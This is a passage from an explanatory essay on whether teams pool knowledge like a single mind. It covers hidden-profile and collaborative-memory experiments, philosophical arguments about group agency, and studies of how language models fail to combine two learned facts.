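In an experiment published in 2006, 760 students at the University of Illinois worked on such puzzles alone or in groups of two to five. The researchers compared each size of group with the best of the same number of people who had worked alone. This baseline is a form of nominal group, in which the output of separate individuals is pooled for comparison with a real group. It is more demanding than the average individual's score, because a group of four has four chances of including an excellent solver and would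 tend to beat that average even if the other three members contributed nothing.

Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials and proposed more complex sums than the best of an equal number of individuals. Pairs did worse than the larger groups, but groups of four and five did not clearly do better than groups of three.

This is direct evidence that a group can outperform its best member, even when the group is made up of students with no long history together. But the puzzle suits groups unusually well. Only one person has to think of adding all ten letters, and the others can immediately check that the total is 45. They can also catch a faulty deduction before it wastes a trial. A ward doctor who hears two specialists recommend different doses can't check so quickly who is right.

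As in the radio experiments, nobody had to explain a specialty to anyone else. The researchers also counted trials, not the time people spent. If every trial takes equally long, a group of four that finishes in five trials uses as much working time as one person who needs 20.

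## Knowledge that a team holds but does not use

People hiring a colleague or choosing a treatment can rarely check an idea as quickly as the students working on Laughlin's code-breaking puzzle could, and each person may know only some of the relevant facts. Such groups often have all the facts they need between them and still choose wrongly.

The psychologist Ivan Steiner used the term "process loss" for the gap between what a group could achieve with its members' knowledge and abilities and what it actually achieves. A team that thought as one system would have little process loss. Many groups in experiments have a great deal, which is the best evidence against treating them as integrated systems.

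### Seven reasons against four

Suppose three partners in a medical practice have to hire either Anna or Ben. There are seven reasons to hire Anna and four to hire Ben, all equally good. All three partners know Ben's four reasons and one of Anna's, and each partner also knows two reasons for Anna that the others have not heard.

| | Reasons for Anna | Reasons for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| First partner knows | A1, A2, A3 | B1, B2, B3, B4 |
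| Second partner knows | A1, A4, A5 | B1, B2, B3, B4 |
| Third partner knows | A1, A6, A7 | B1, B2, B3, B4 |
| Together they know | 7 | 4 |

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, use these numbers to explain what researchers now call a hidden profile. Each partner arrives preferring Ben, knowing four reasons to choose him and three to choose Anna. Discussion should correct this preference, because each partner can tell the others something new in Anna's favor but nothing new in Ben's.

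However, people rarely say everything they know in a meeting, and a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. Stasser later expressed this as a formula. If each person who knows a fact has a probability *p* of mentioning it, all *n* of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that somebody mentions it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If *p* is 0.3, a fact that all three partners know has a 1 − 0.7³ = 66% chance of coming up, and a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. On average, the partners will mention 4 × 0.66 = 2.6 reasons for Ben and 0.66 + (6 × 0.3) = 2.5 for Anna. The discussion sounds balanced, although the facts favour Anna by seven to four.

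Even a fair-minded partner can get this wrong. Suppose she ignores how often she hears each point and simply counts all the reasons she now knows. She began at four to three for Ben, so she has to hear at least two of the four reasons for Anna that are new to her before Anna moves ahead. The chance of this is

1 − 0.7⁴ − (4 × 0.3 × 0.7³) = 35%.

So Ben is still ahead or level about two times in three. Stasser and Titus add that people tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. If this halved the chance that a partner mentions one of her own reasons for Anna, from 30% to 15%, the chance that Anna comes out ahead would fall from 35% to 11%.

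Adding people makes the imbalance worse. In a group of ten, a fact everyone knows would come up 97% of the time, but a fact only one member knows would still come up just 30% of the time. A larger group may hold more knowledge, but what each member alone knows has to compete with more discussion of familiar facts.

In terms of the four steps, the partners hold the right answer but fail to transfer it. They also have trouble locating it, because they cannot ask for a reason they do not know exists.

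### Choosing a student president

Stasser and Titus tested their idea on 228 students at Miami University in Ohio, who met in groups of four to choose among three invented candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points, the other two had four each, and every candidate had four bad points. Other students had rated the points beforehand, so "best" meant only having more of the qualities students wanted.

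In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read only two of the best candidate's good points but all four of his bad ones. The members of each of these groups still had all eight good points between them, and the researchers had warned everyone that other members might have different information.

When everyone had read everything, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the facts were divided, only 18% did. Discussion made the mistake more common in one version, where the researchers divided the facts to favour a particular rival. Of those students, 61% preferred the rival before the discussion and 75% did afterwards. After the discussion, students in groups with divided facts remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had read beforehand, but no more of his faults.

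Of the 47 groups that started with a clear favourite, 43 chose that candidate. Stasser and Titus had expected groups whose members disagreed at the start to share more information and find the best candidate more often, but they did not. Only seven of the groups in which the facts were divided among members chose the best candidate, and all seven started with at least two members who already preferred him.

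How much these groups lost depends on the standard of comparison. *Process gains in group decision making* measures a group's potential by the average quality of its members' decisions before discussion. In the version that favoured one rival, 25% of members preferred the best candidate beforehand and 24% of groups chose him, so by this standard the groups lost almost nothing. They lost much more when compared with groups whose members had all the facts. That comparison is more relevant here, because calling a team one system implies that it can use the knowledge it holds.

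### What later studies found

*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. Groups that shared more information performed better (a correlation of .42). The correlation was .50 when researchers measured how much groups discussed facts that only one member had, and .32 when they measured how openly members talked in general. Sharing also predicted objective results, such as profits or scores in a simulation, but less strongly (.21, from eight studies).

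Groups spent much more time on facts that everyone already knew than on facts only some members knew. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch report this tendency as a correlation of .69, which they convert to a gap of 1.38 standard deviations, apparently with an approximation that works better for weaker correlations. The usual formula gives 1.9, which is closer to the gap of about two standard deviations that Lu, Yuan and McLeod found in a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies.

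Lu and colleagues also found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members had all the information. Meta-analyses often compare odds, and if this one does, the difference is smaller than it sounds. For example, if fully informed groups succeeded 80% of the time, or four times for every failure, groups with a hidden profile would succeed once for every two failures, or 33% of the time. They would succeed only 10% of the time if the figure compares probabilities.

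The teams that most need to share information seem to share the least. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups shared more when their members were similar and when more members could have reached the right answer alone. A panel of specialists with different training has neither advantage. Bachrach and colleagues found a similar pattern for transactive memory.

### When people hear the facts and still choose wrongly

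A group can use a fact only after a member mentions it. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about what all three members already knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

But people may hear a fact without giving it enough weight. In 2003, Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt gave people part of the information about a decision and then let them read an invented discussion that included every fact. Many kept the wrong preference they had formed from the partial information. Researchers call this the individual preference effect. *Gender, Hidden Profiles and the Individual Preference Effect* pools nine studies and focuses on people making such decisions individually. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes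 mention in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* that there may also be too much information to remember, and that people remember more of what supports the option they first preferred.

These failures to combine knowledge can also occur when a person works alone. A doctor who settles on a diagnosis after three test results may discount the next four, despite having all seven. Part of the loss in hidden-profile experiments therefore comes from weaknesses in human judgement rather than from teamwork.

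### Remembering less together

Groups also lose knowledge when they have no decision to make. Suppose one person working alone remembers items 1 to 6 from a list and another remembers items 4 to 9. Their combined lists contain nine different items, which is the score of the nominal group. If the same two people recall only seven items when working together, they have done better than either did alone but worse than their separate efforts combined. Psychologists call this shortfall collaborative inhibition.

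Marion and Thorley (2016), in *A meta-analytic review of collaborative inhibition and postcollaborative memory*, combined 75 results from 64 studies and found that collaborative inhibition is robust. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Analysis of Collaborative Inhibition Moderation by Gender, Membership, Culture, and Memory Monitoring*, estimated its average size at 0.54 standard deviations, or 0.40 after adjusting for missing studies. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.54 means about 71% of nominal groups recall more than the average real group.

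The leading explanation is that people disrupt one another's way of searching their memory. A couple who have lost their shopping list, for example, might try to recall it together. She remembers it by walking through the shop in her mind, while he goes meal by meal. She says milk and is about to say butter, which is on the next shelf, when he says rice because he is thinking about Thursday's curry. She loses her place in the dairy aisle and never gets to the butter, which she would have remembered if she had been working alone.

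Marion and Thorley tested three predictions of this explanation. The loss should be larger in bigger groups, where there are more interruptions; with items that do not fall into obvious categories, because people are then more likely to organise them differently; and when people can speak in any order. The results fitted all three, and strangers lost more than people who knew one another.

Causes other than disruption probably contribute. Hearing some items may make the rest harder to retrieve, and Marion and Thorley could not rule this out. Barber, Harris and Rajaram argue in *Why two heads apart are better than two heads together* that disruption alone does not explain a growing body of evidence. Laziness is a less likely cause, since Luo and colleagues cite experiments in which the loss remained when people had more reason to try. The effect of group size is in doubt. *Memory transmission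 in small groups and large networks*, a large online study, found no sign that larger groups lost more, although it had enough participants to detect such an effect.

In the shopping example, the butter is still in her memory, but the team cannot retrieve it when it needs it. A directory would not help, because he could know that she remembers the dairy products and still interrupt her. People who have recalled something together usually remember more when later tested alone, partly because they have heard the material again. A team can avoid much of the loss by having everyone write down what they remember before anyone speaks.

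### Telling a group who knows what

Defenders of the integrated team can reply that these groups had no directory of who knew what. In 1995, Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum gave groups of three students a murder mystery in which each student had extra clues about a different suspect. When the researchers told the whole group who had extra clues about which suspect, the students brought up more of the clues that only one of them had. Telling each student privately about his or her own extra clues did not have this effect.

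A public role gives its holder a reason to speak and others a reason to ask. Suppose public roles doubled the chance that each of the partners mentions her own reasons for Anna, from 30% to 60%. The chance that a fair-minded partner would end up knowing more reasons for Anna than for Ben would rise from 35% to 82%. The 60% is invented, but the example shows that a modest change in what people say could greatly change what they conclude.

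This reply is strong in a hospital, where everyone knows who the kidney specialist is. It is weaker for facts outside anybody's role. The patient with heart failure may have told only her physiotherapist that she has been taking ibuprofen for a sore knee. Ibuprofen can harm her kidneys and make her retain fluid, but nobody would think to ask the physiotherapist about her kidneys. Public roles also do little to help when a doctor hears about the ibuprofen and thinks it unimportant.

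It can also help if a group believes its problem can be solved. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* describes an experiment in which students discussed a murder mystery. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to solve it, and others believed they could only make a judgement. When the critical clues were divided among the members, the groups that believed they could solve it identified the culprit more often. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also found that groups shared more information when tasks had a demonstrable answer and when discussions had some structure, such as an instruction to go through all the information before deciding. A hospital can easily introduce such an instruction, but some hard cases have no demonstrable answer.

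The Miami experiment also removed the written records that most working teams have. The researchers collected the candidate descriptions before the discussion, so the students had to rely on memory. If the students had kept the pages and written every point on one board, they could have counted eight good points for the best candidate. Hutchins's navigation crews had this kind of help from their log and chart. But a record helps only with what somebody has put into it, and the physiotherapist may not have written down the ibuprofen.

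### People who know each other

Most of these experiments used people who barely knew each other or had never met, and who worked together for less than an hour or two. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, tested whether this matters, using another mystery with several suspects. Groups of strangers were the most likely to identify the culprit when everyone had all the clues, but groups with at least two members who knew each other did best when the critical clues were divided. The strangers tended to add up their opinions, while people who knew each other pooled their information. This is direct evidence that familiarity can help with a hidden profile, although strangers might do better when all members have the same information.

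Familiarity also seems to reduce the loss in shared recall. Luo and colleagues found a loss of 0.75 standard deviations among strangers and 0.45 among acquaintances, but no statistically significant loss among friends or couples. Couples showed a slight gain of 0.19, but this estimate came from only nine results, and its margin of error ran from a loss of 0.31 to a gain of 0.69. All the couples were also of opposite sexes, and the same analysis found no significant loss in opposite-sex pairs generally, so the couples' history together may not explain their result.

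Barnier, Harris and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Facilitation in Older Couples*, studied 39 Australian couples aged 68 to 90, who had been married for 49 years on average. They tested the partners separately at home and then together a week later. When tested together, the partners could prompt each other, unlike Wegner's dating couples, whose answers were only added up.

| Average number recalled | Apart, with answers pooled | Together |
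|---|---|---|
| 24-word list, first attempt | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| 24-word list, fourth attempt | 20.5 | 20.4 |
| European countries | 26.6 | 29.8 |
| Mutual friends | 30.9 | 47.6 |

At first, the couples lost about two words by working together, as strangers usually do. The loss had disappeared by the fourth attempt, and on the other two tasks they gained. Avoiding duplicates cannot explain the whole gain in friends named. Each partner named 18.8 friends alone, so even with no duplicates their separate lists would have totalled about 38, fewer than they named together.

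The comparison is still biased in the couples' favor. Each person had two minutes alone, but the couple had four minutes together, so both partners could think for twice as long. The researchers also asked for the names of countries and friends in both tests and always gave the separate test first, so partners had a week to think of names they had missed or discuss them. A fairer test would give each person four minutes alone and have some couples do the joint session first.

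Barnier and colleagues retested 32 of the couples about two years later and found much the same pattern. Couples who had gained most on countries, friends and the last attempt at the word list tended to do so again, with correlations of about .5. This may overstate how stable the skill is, because the researchers calculated both gains by subtracting the same original scores from when partners were tested apart. A couple who scored unusually low on those original tests would look like good collaborators both times.

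Couples who organised their search together, for example by agreeing to start with their friends from church, gained more on the friends task and on the first attempt at the word list. This fits the idea that people lose items because they search in different orders, since partners who are both thinking about church are less likely to interrupt each other's train of thought. How close the couples felt to each other made no detectable difference. These results suggest that colleagues could learn the same habit without having spent decades together.

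Not every long-married couple has this skill. In an earlier study of 12 older couples by Harris and colleagues, some recalled more names from their social club together and others recalled fewer. The successful couples prompted each other, repeated what the other had said and avoided corrections. In another study that Barnier and colleagues describe, older couples recalled fewer items together on average, but those who divided responsibility and agreed on the division did not.

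Experienced pilots are a closer parallel to a working team. Barnier and colleagues report that pilots, who are trained to communicate effectively, recalled more together than separately when the material was about flying. Much like the church-going couples, pilots share an order for going through such material, and they have practised acknowledging what the other says.

Even so, a shared order for searching memory helps most when both people know roughly the same things. Two pilots can prompt each other about an approach because both have flown many, and a husband can prompt his wife about friends they have in common. A cardiologist has no such cues for what a kidney specialist knows, and none of the studies of couples or pilots tested whether people with different training could learn to prompt each other as effectively.

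## Whether a team counts as a mind

Some philosophers would say that each of the long-married couples who named more friends together than apart had a memory of its own. Others would say that the husband remembered some friends, the wife remembered others, and they reminded each other. Both sides can accept all the experiment's results, because they disagree about what a memory is and what kind of thing can have one.

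### Otto's notebook and Otto's wife

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a person's thinking sometimes takes place partly outside the body. Their best-known example is Otto, who has early Alzheimer's disease. When he wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the museum's location in his notebook, whereas most people would rely on memory. Under Clark and Chalmers's "parity principle", which Blomberg quotes in full in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, a part of the world is part of someone's thinking if it does a job that we would readily call thinking had it happened in the head.

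Suppose Otto asks his wife for the location instead, and she always knows it. By the parity principle, some of her memory seems to be part of his mind. Clark and Chalmers allowed for this possibility, but Blomberg points out that the extended mind would still centre on one person's brain. Otto's mind would include some of his wife's memory, but the couple would not have a mind of its own. The principle alone therefore can't show that a team thinks.

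Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that the argument fails even for the notebook, because it confuses coupling with constitution. An electric kettle can't boil water without a power station, but the power station isn't part of the boiling. In the same way, Otto's thinking may depend on his notebook without taking place in it. According to Blomberg, they hold that everything with the distinctive marks of cognition does in fact happen in brains, though not as a logical necessity. On their view, Hutchins saw a ship's crew carry out a computation, but the only thinking happened in the sailors' heads.

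A defender of group minds can reply that neurons are coupled too. No single neuron remembers where a museum is, and people remember because many neurons act on one another. Coupling is therefore no objection to the claim that a system's parts produce a memory only in combination. But the reply gives no positive reason to think that two partners form such a system, and most coupled things, such as a kettle and the power station that supplies it, do not.

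### Testing whether a team is more than a sum

Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010), in *Recognizing group cognition*, try to supply that reason. They take one capacity at a time, such as memory or problem solving, and ask whether it makes sense to attribute it to a group, rather than trying to define thinking in general. They also extend the parity principle to groups, so that if a group handles a task through a process that would count as cognitive in one person's head, the group is performing that cognitive process.

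Ludwig describes one of their examples, a game that 106 people played online in 18 groups. A computer picked a number from 51 to 100. Each player entered a number from 0 to 50, and the group tried to make its total match the computer's number. After each round, the players learned whether the total was too high or too low, and in some games by how much.

Suppose the target is 60 and three players each enter 25, for a total of 75. They are told the total is 15 too high. If all three subtract 15, the total falls to 30, which is twice as far off. If one player subtracts 15 and the others repeat their numbers, they hit the target. Over repeated games, some players came to react strongly to the feedback and others hardly at all. Groups in which this division was sharper improved more, but smaller groups still did better than larger ones.

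Theiner and colleagues call such abilities emergent, in a sense they take from the philosopher William Wimsatt. Wimsatt contrasts emergent properties with aggregative ones, which must pass four tests. An aggregative property stays the same when the parts change places, grows or shrinks in step with the number of parts, survives taking the whole apart and putting it back together, and doesn't depend on the parts helping or hindering one another. The weight of a bag of sand passes all four tests. A property that fails any of them is emergent to that extent.

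Theiner (2013) applies this approach to groups whose members know who knows what, in *Transactive Memory Systems: A Mechanistic Analysis of Emergent Group Memory*. To see how the tests work at the charity, suppose that Priya, Tom and their colleague Ruth each remember 20 different facts. As in the earlier calculation, when Priya needs a fact from a colleague, she asks the right one 80% of the time, and the answer reaches her intact 90% of the time.

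| What changes | Facts the team holds | Facts Priya can use |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 49 |
| Tom and Ruth swap everything they know without telling Priya | 60 | 27 |
| A fourth colleague brings 20 new facts, but Priya doesn't know it | 80 | 49 |
| The team splits up and reunites after everyone has forgotten who knows what | 60 | 38 |

After the swap, Priya goes to the right person only 20% of the time, so she can use about 27 facts (20 + 40 × 0.2 × 0.9). After the reunion, she has to guess between two colleagues and is right half the time. The number of facts the team holds passes these three tests. The number Priya can use fails all three, and it also fails the test about interaction, because Tom's knowledge of tax helps her only if she knows to ask him. Real teams seem to behave similarly. In the assembly experiment that Lewis and Herndon describe, groups did worse after a newcomer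 replaced one of their members.

Emergence of this kind is common, and it can be harmful. Strangers who interrupt each other and recall fewer words together than apart fail the test about interaction as clearly as a couple who prompt each other well. Ludwig notes that waves in water are also emergent, so emergence is not enough to make a team a mind.

A sceptic might add that all the figures for the charity come from facts about its three or four members and whom they ask. Theiner accepts that group memory can be explained in this way, but still thinks it is emergent. In his view, a group's way of processing information depends on what happens in its members' brains but can't be reduced to it. He compares such explanations to neuroscientists' explanations of memory, which describe how parts of the brain work together but don't imply that the memory isn't real.

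### Three judges and one verdict

Christian List and Philip Pettit make a different case for group minds in their 2011 book *Group Agency*, starting from how groups combine judgments. In the standard example, three judges decide whether a builder must pay damages. He is liable only if he had a valid contract and broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he break it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
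| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the court, voting by majority on each question, accepts both conditions for liability and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. It can avoid this by voting only on the contract and the breach, and deducing the verdict from those two results. It then holds the builder liable, although two of its three judges think he isn't.

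List and Pettit conclude that a group which keeps its judgments consistent in such ways can have a view that differs from its members' views on the same question. It can then be an agent, which they define as something that represents the world, has motives, and can combine the two to act. List adds that economists explain what firms do by treating them as having beliefs and aims, and he thinks we should provisionally accept that whatever our best theories refer to exists.

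Flanagan (2018) interprets the inconsistent majority differently. A person can tell us what she intends, which lets us check a theory about her intentions. A group can't do this, so we can identify its intentions only from whatever determines them, such as its members' votes. If a voting rule produces inconsistent answers, the natural conclusion is that the group is sometimes irrational. The example doesn't show that the group has intentions beyond those the rule determines.

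Rupert (2019) argues in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds* that the members' own states of mind are enough to explain what a group does. He imagines an appeal court whose judges all vote to uphold a conviction, although none of them believes the defendant is guilty. One may feel bound by precedent, and another may fear a riot. The judges' individual reasons fully explain the decision, so we have no grounds to suppose that the court itself believes the defendant is guilty.

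List and Pettit reply that a group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes in such a complicated way that outsiders can't deal with the group member by member. Rupert finds this puzzling, because their own book sets out procedures that show whose vote matters on which question. The builder's lawyer, for example, needs to change only one judge's mind about the contract, and lobbyists use this kind of knowledge in their work.

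This objection is strong for a court of three but weaker for a company of 50,000. A full account of the company's prices might have to cover thousands of people's habits and commitments, many of them acquired from predecessors who have left. An economist may predict the prices better by assuming that the company wants profit. That is a good reason to treat the company as an agent in economics, but it doesn't show that the company wants profit in the way a person wants things.

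Before accepting that companies have beliefs, Rupert would want evidence that the relevant company states are of the same natural kind as human beliefs. He proposes a test based on how scientists extend their models. A physicist can start with a simple equation for a pendulum, then add terms for friction and an outside push to cover a whole family of oscillating systems. If a good model of human belief also fitted companies after small changes like these, that would be evidence that companies have beliefs. Rupert thinks this unlikely, because detailed models of human memory and vision describe mechanisms that companies don't have, but he leaves the matter to future research.

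He also doubts that groups are flexible enough to have minds. A basketball team does little as a team except play basketball, while each player can also cook, tell a joke and study for an exam. A person is more flexible than any specialised part of their brain, but a group is usually less flexible than its members. In reply, *The multiple, interacting levels of cognitive systems (MILCS) perspective on group cognition* (Goldstone and Theiner, 2017) argues that clever people can be the interacting parts of clever groups, so the members' abilities don't make talk of group cognition unnecessary. Some groups are also more flexible than a basketball team. A hospital can treat burns and deliver babies, but it can't decide to learn something unrelated to its work, such as the violin, as any of its nurses can.

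Rupert made the same complaint about chess programs and self-driving cars, which he thought were too specialised to be truly intelligent. The complaint now applies less to language models with many specialties than to most teams, although a wide range of abilities wouldn't by itself give those models minds either.

### Lifting a piano

People often say that a team solved a problem when no member could have solved it alone. It is tempting to conclude that something other than the members must have done the solving. Ludwig argues that this misreads the sentence. "We lifted a piano" can mean that each of us lifted one separately, or that we lifted one together. If *e* stands for an event and *x* for a member of the group, the two meanings are:

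- Separately: for each *x* there is an *e* such that *x* is an agent of *e*, and *e* is the lifting of a piano.
- Together: there is an *e* such that each *x* is an agent of *e*, and *e* is the lifting of a piano.

The two differ only in the order of "for each *x*" and "there is an *e*". Neither mentions an agent in addition to the people lifting. The same is true of "We solved the crossword" and of a claim that a team assembled a radio. A person who builds a radio alone has to know every step, but a team can build one without the team itself knowing every step, just as four people can lift a piano without forming a single being strong enough to lift it.

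Ludwig also thinks the parity principle for groups faces a dilemma. On one reading, a group's process counts as cognitive if it turns the same inputs into the same outputs as a person's thinking. The steps in between are then irrelevant, which is a crude form of behaviourism that few philosophers now accept. On the other reading, the steps in between must also be the same. We would then have to know already whether those steps amount to thinking, and imagining them inside a head doesn't help us tell.

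In another of his examples, three people work on a problem one after another, each spending a lifetime on it and starting where the last one stopped. The third finishes it. None of them could have done it alone, but they were never alive at the same time, so it is hard to believe that a group mind was thinking about the problem throughout.

Ludwig accepts that a group could in principle have a mind, but he argues that a shared result is not enough to show that it does. Anyone who claims that a team has a mind therefore has to find a shared mental process, with steps that pass between people.

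### Rebuilding a memory together

Huebner, in *Transactive Memory Reconstructed*, claims to have found one, using assumptions the critics should like. He starts with individuals and treats thinking as work on representations. His argument depends on how individual memory works. Psychologists have found that people store a sketch of an event and fill in the rest when they recall it. When Frederic Bartlett asked Cambridge students to recall a Native American folktale years after they had read it, many replaced its strange details with what their own culture led them to expect.

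Huebner argues that if remembering includes this filling in, two people can sometimes do it together. Suppose a couple are trying to recall their first date. She remembers rain. That reminds him of sharing an umbrella, which reminds her that they had to walk because the buses had stopped, a detail neither had thought of for years. The sketches are stored in two brains, but the couple turn them into a memory by talking. Celia Harris and colleagues found that couples who cued each other this way sometimes recalled details that neither had remembered alone, which supports this description.

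Huebner wants to distinguish thinking together from using a tool by asking whether the parties collaborate or one merely exploits the other. He rejects Wegner's later suggestion that the internet has made us part of "the biggest, smartest mind ever", because a search engine supplies information but doesn't rebuild a memory with its user. By this standard, a couple isn't thinking together if one partner acts as the authority and the other just says "uh-huh", because the result is one person's memory told to an audience. Huebner also thinks Wegner's experiment with dating couples can't settle the matter, because its scores can't be used to tell whether partners collaborated or only relied on each other.

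Ludwig could answer that two people are still remembering, each using the other's words as a cue. Huebner responds that what happens inside each person can't explain what the couple does as a whole, because the exchanges produce the memory. This is the best reply to the individualists, since it specifies a process and where it takes place. But one can still count the exchanges as causes of two separate memories, and no recording of the conversation could show which description is right.

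The case is also narrow, because Huebner's argument is about events that both people lived through, whereas a cardiologist and a kidney specialist mostly need knowledge that only one of them has. The two doctors might reason aloud about a patient in a similar way, but that would need separate evidence. A shared memory may also be wrong. Elizabeth Loftus found that people can absorb a false suggestion into their memory of an event, so a husband who confidently misremembers the umbrella could leave the couple with a vivid memory of something that never happened.

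### What a ship's crew would need

Hutchins went further than Huebner and credited a whole navigation team with perception, memory and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Blomberg agrees that it can be useful to describe the team as a computer, but asks why its computations should count as cognition.

One possible answer is to draw the boundary of a thinking system where the flow of information narrows. A great deal of information passes between the parts of a brain, but on a ship, the sailors outside send the plotter only a few digits at a time over a telephone line. This standard would therefore put a boundary within the crew, between those sailors and the plotter.

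Blomberg concludes that Hutchins's theory, as an account of human cognition, depends on the crew having some agency of its own. This is a large assumption, because the sailors' own knowledge and aims seem to explain what the crew does. Blomberg leaves open whether such agency exists and suggests looking for representations that play a role in how the system functions, although no member has them in mind. These would be hard to find on a Navy bridge, where somebody understands every bearing and every line on the chart.

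Hutchins's supporters could follow the philosopher Ronald Giere, who treats "cognition" as a technical term that scientists may define as they like. For Giere, the crew is a cognitive system because it keeps producing knowledge of the ship's position, even though that knowledge is in the plotter's head. This view is close to the weakest claim about teams, that they process information. It keeps what Hutchins discovered about ships and cockpits, but gives up the claim that the crew itself perceives or remembers anything.

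### Integration, agency and consciousness

Much of this dispute persists because "mind" can mean a system whose parts work closely together, one that has its own aims, or one that has experiences.

Integration is a matter of degree. Rupert suggests measuring it by how reliably parts contribute together, in changing combinations, to many kinds of intelligent behaviour. For example, the parts of the visual system that detect edges and judge shape from shading work together when a person walks across a room, catches a ball or reads a map. A surgical team may be closely integrated during an operation, but it hardly exists as a unit outside the operating theatre. Rupert doesn't think a high score would be enough for a team to count as a mind, since a biological or chemical system that doesn't think could also score highly.

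A group can have a good claim to agency without being closely integrated. Judges may barely speak between hearings, yet their court has a procedure for reaching a view and acting on it. Conversely, people who wear paths into a lawn respond closely to one another's tracks but have no joint plan.

Whether a group can be conscious is a further question. Theiner and colleagues defend group memory and group problem solving, but think consciousness clearly doesn't extend to groups. List accepts group agents but also denies that groups are conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes group consciousness more seriously in his 2015 paper "If materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious".

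Of the three, integration most directly affects how well a team performs. If philosophers agreed that a surgical team has a mind, the team would not work any faster or know any more about surgery.

The three judges show how much organisation can matter when nothing else changes. Suppose each judge answers each question correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors, and the builder broke a valid contract. The court correctly holds him liable 0.784² = 61.5% of the time if the judges vote on the two questions separately, but only 48.5% of the time if each judge reaches a verdict alone and they vote on that. If he had a contract and kept it, the court wrongly holds him liable 16.9% of the time when the judges vote on the separate questions and 11.4% of the time when they vote on the verdict. The court can choose its rule by deciding which mistake is worse, without settling whether it has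 a mind.

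## How well an AI system combines what it knows

A language model, like the court of three judges, can go wrong when it combines what it has. People who credit AI systems with a breadth advantage often assume that knowledge is integrated just because it is stored in one set of weights. Researchers have tested this assumption with questions much simpler than how to treat a patient with both heart failure and kidney disease.

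### Joining two facts

Two-hop reasoning means joining two facts through a link that the question doesn't name. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" The link is John Lennon, who performed the song and was married to Yoko Ono.

A model can join the facts by first writing "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon." Each new word depends on the text so far, so once Lennon's name is there, only a simple question about his wife remains.

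The model can also answer "Yoko Ono" straight away, but then it has to retrieve both facts in one pass through its layers. The layers are successive stages of calculation that turn the text so far into a prediction of the next word, and each can use only what earlier layers have produced. If the fact about the song is in layer 20 and the fact about the marriage is in layer 10, the model identifies Lennon too late to retrieve his wife's name.

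A model that correctly answers a two-step question without writing out its reasoning may not have taken both steps. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name near "United States" so often that it gets the right answer without using her birth year. The researchers therefore left out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

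Balesni and his coauthors avoided the problem by inventing their facts. They trained several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 pairs of facts, the training also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", and its answer, so that the models could learn how to join facts. For another 243 pairs, the training included only the separate facts. The models learned these facts and could usually combine them when told to work step by step, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer directly.

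The order of the layers can't be the whole explanation. If the models had stored facts evenly across their layers, about half of the pairs would have been in the right order by chance. The researchers trained the earlier layers on the first facts and the later layers on the second, but this didn't help.

But the same models could combine two facts without writing out their reasoning when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the question itself. They also often succeeded when one fact was real and the other invented. For example, a model that had learned the invented fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. Whether a model can combine two facts therefore depends partly on how it learned them, so testing each fact separately won't show whether it can combine them.

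### Facts that a model can reach from only one direction

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation based on a small eight-layer model that they trained from scratch on artificial facts. The model could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already been the second step of another question in training, but it always failed if that fact had appeared only by itself.

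In the Lennon example, a model asked "Who was Lennon's spouse?" has retrieved Ono by about the fifth layer, and the upper layers only have to turn that result into a word. In the two-hop question, the lower layers have to find Lennon first. The upper layers must then look up his wife, but they never learned to retrieve that fact.

Zhang and colleagues improved the model by passing its calculations through the same layers twice, so that the layers that retrieved Lennon could then retrieve Ono. Writing out the intermediate step has a similar effect, because the lower layers then read Lennon's name as part of the text. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a training method that brought accuracy on two-hop questions close to that of written steps, in less time.

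A related problem can affect even a single fact. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) cautions that this shorthand can mislead, because not every statement is reversible. For example, "Every surgeon is a doctor" doesn't imply that every doctor is a surgeon. The curse concerns facts that hold in both directions.

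For example, a model may have learned about a rare side effect only from leaflets that name the drug before the symptom. It might answer a question about the drug correctly but fail to suggest the drug when a doctor describes the symptom. Similarly, in a phone book it's easy to find a number from a name but very slow to find a name from a number.

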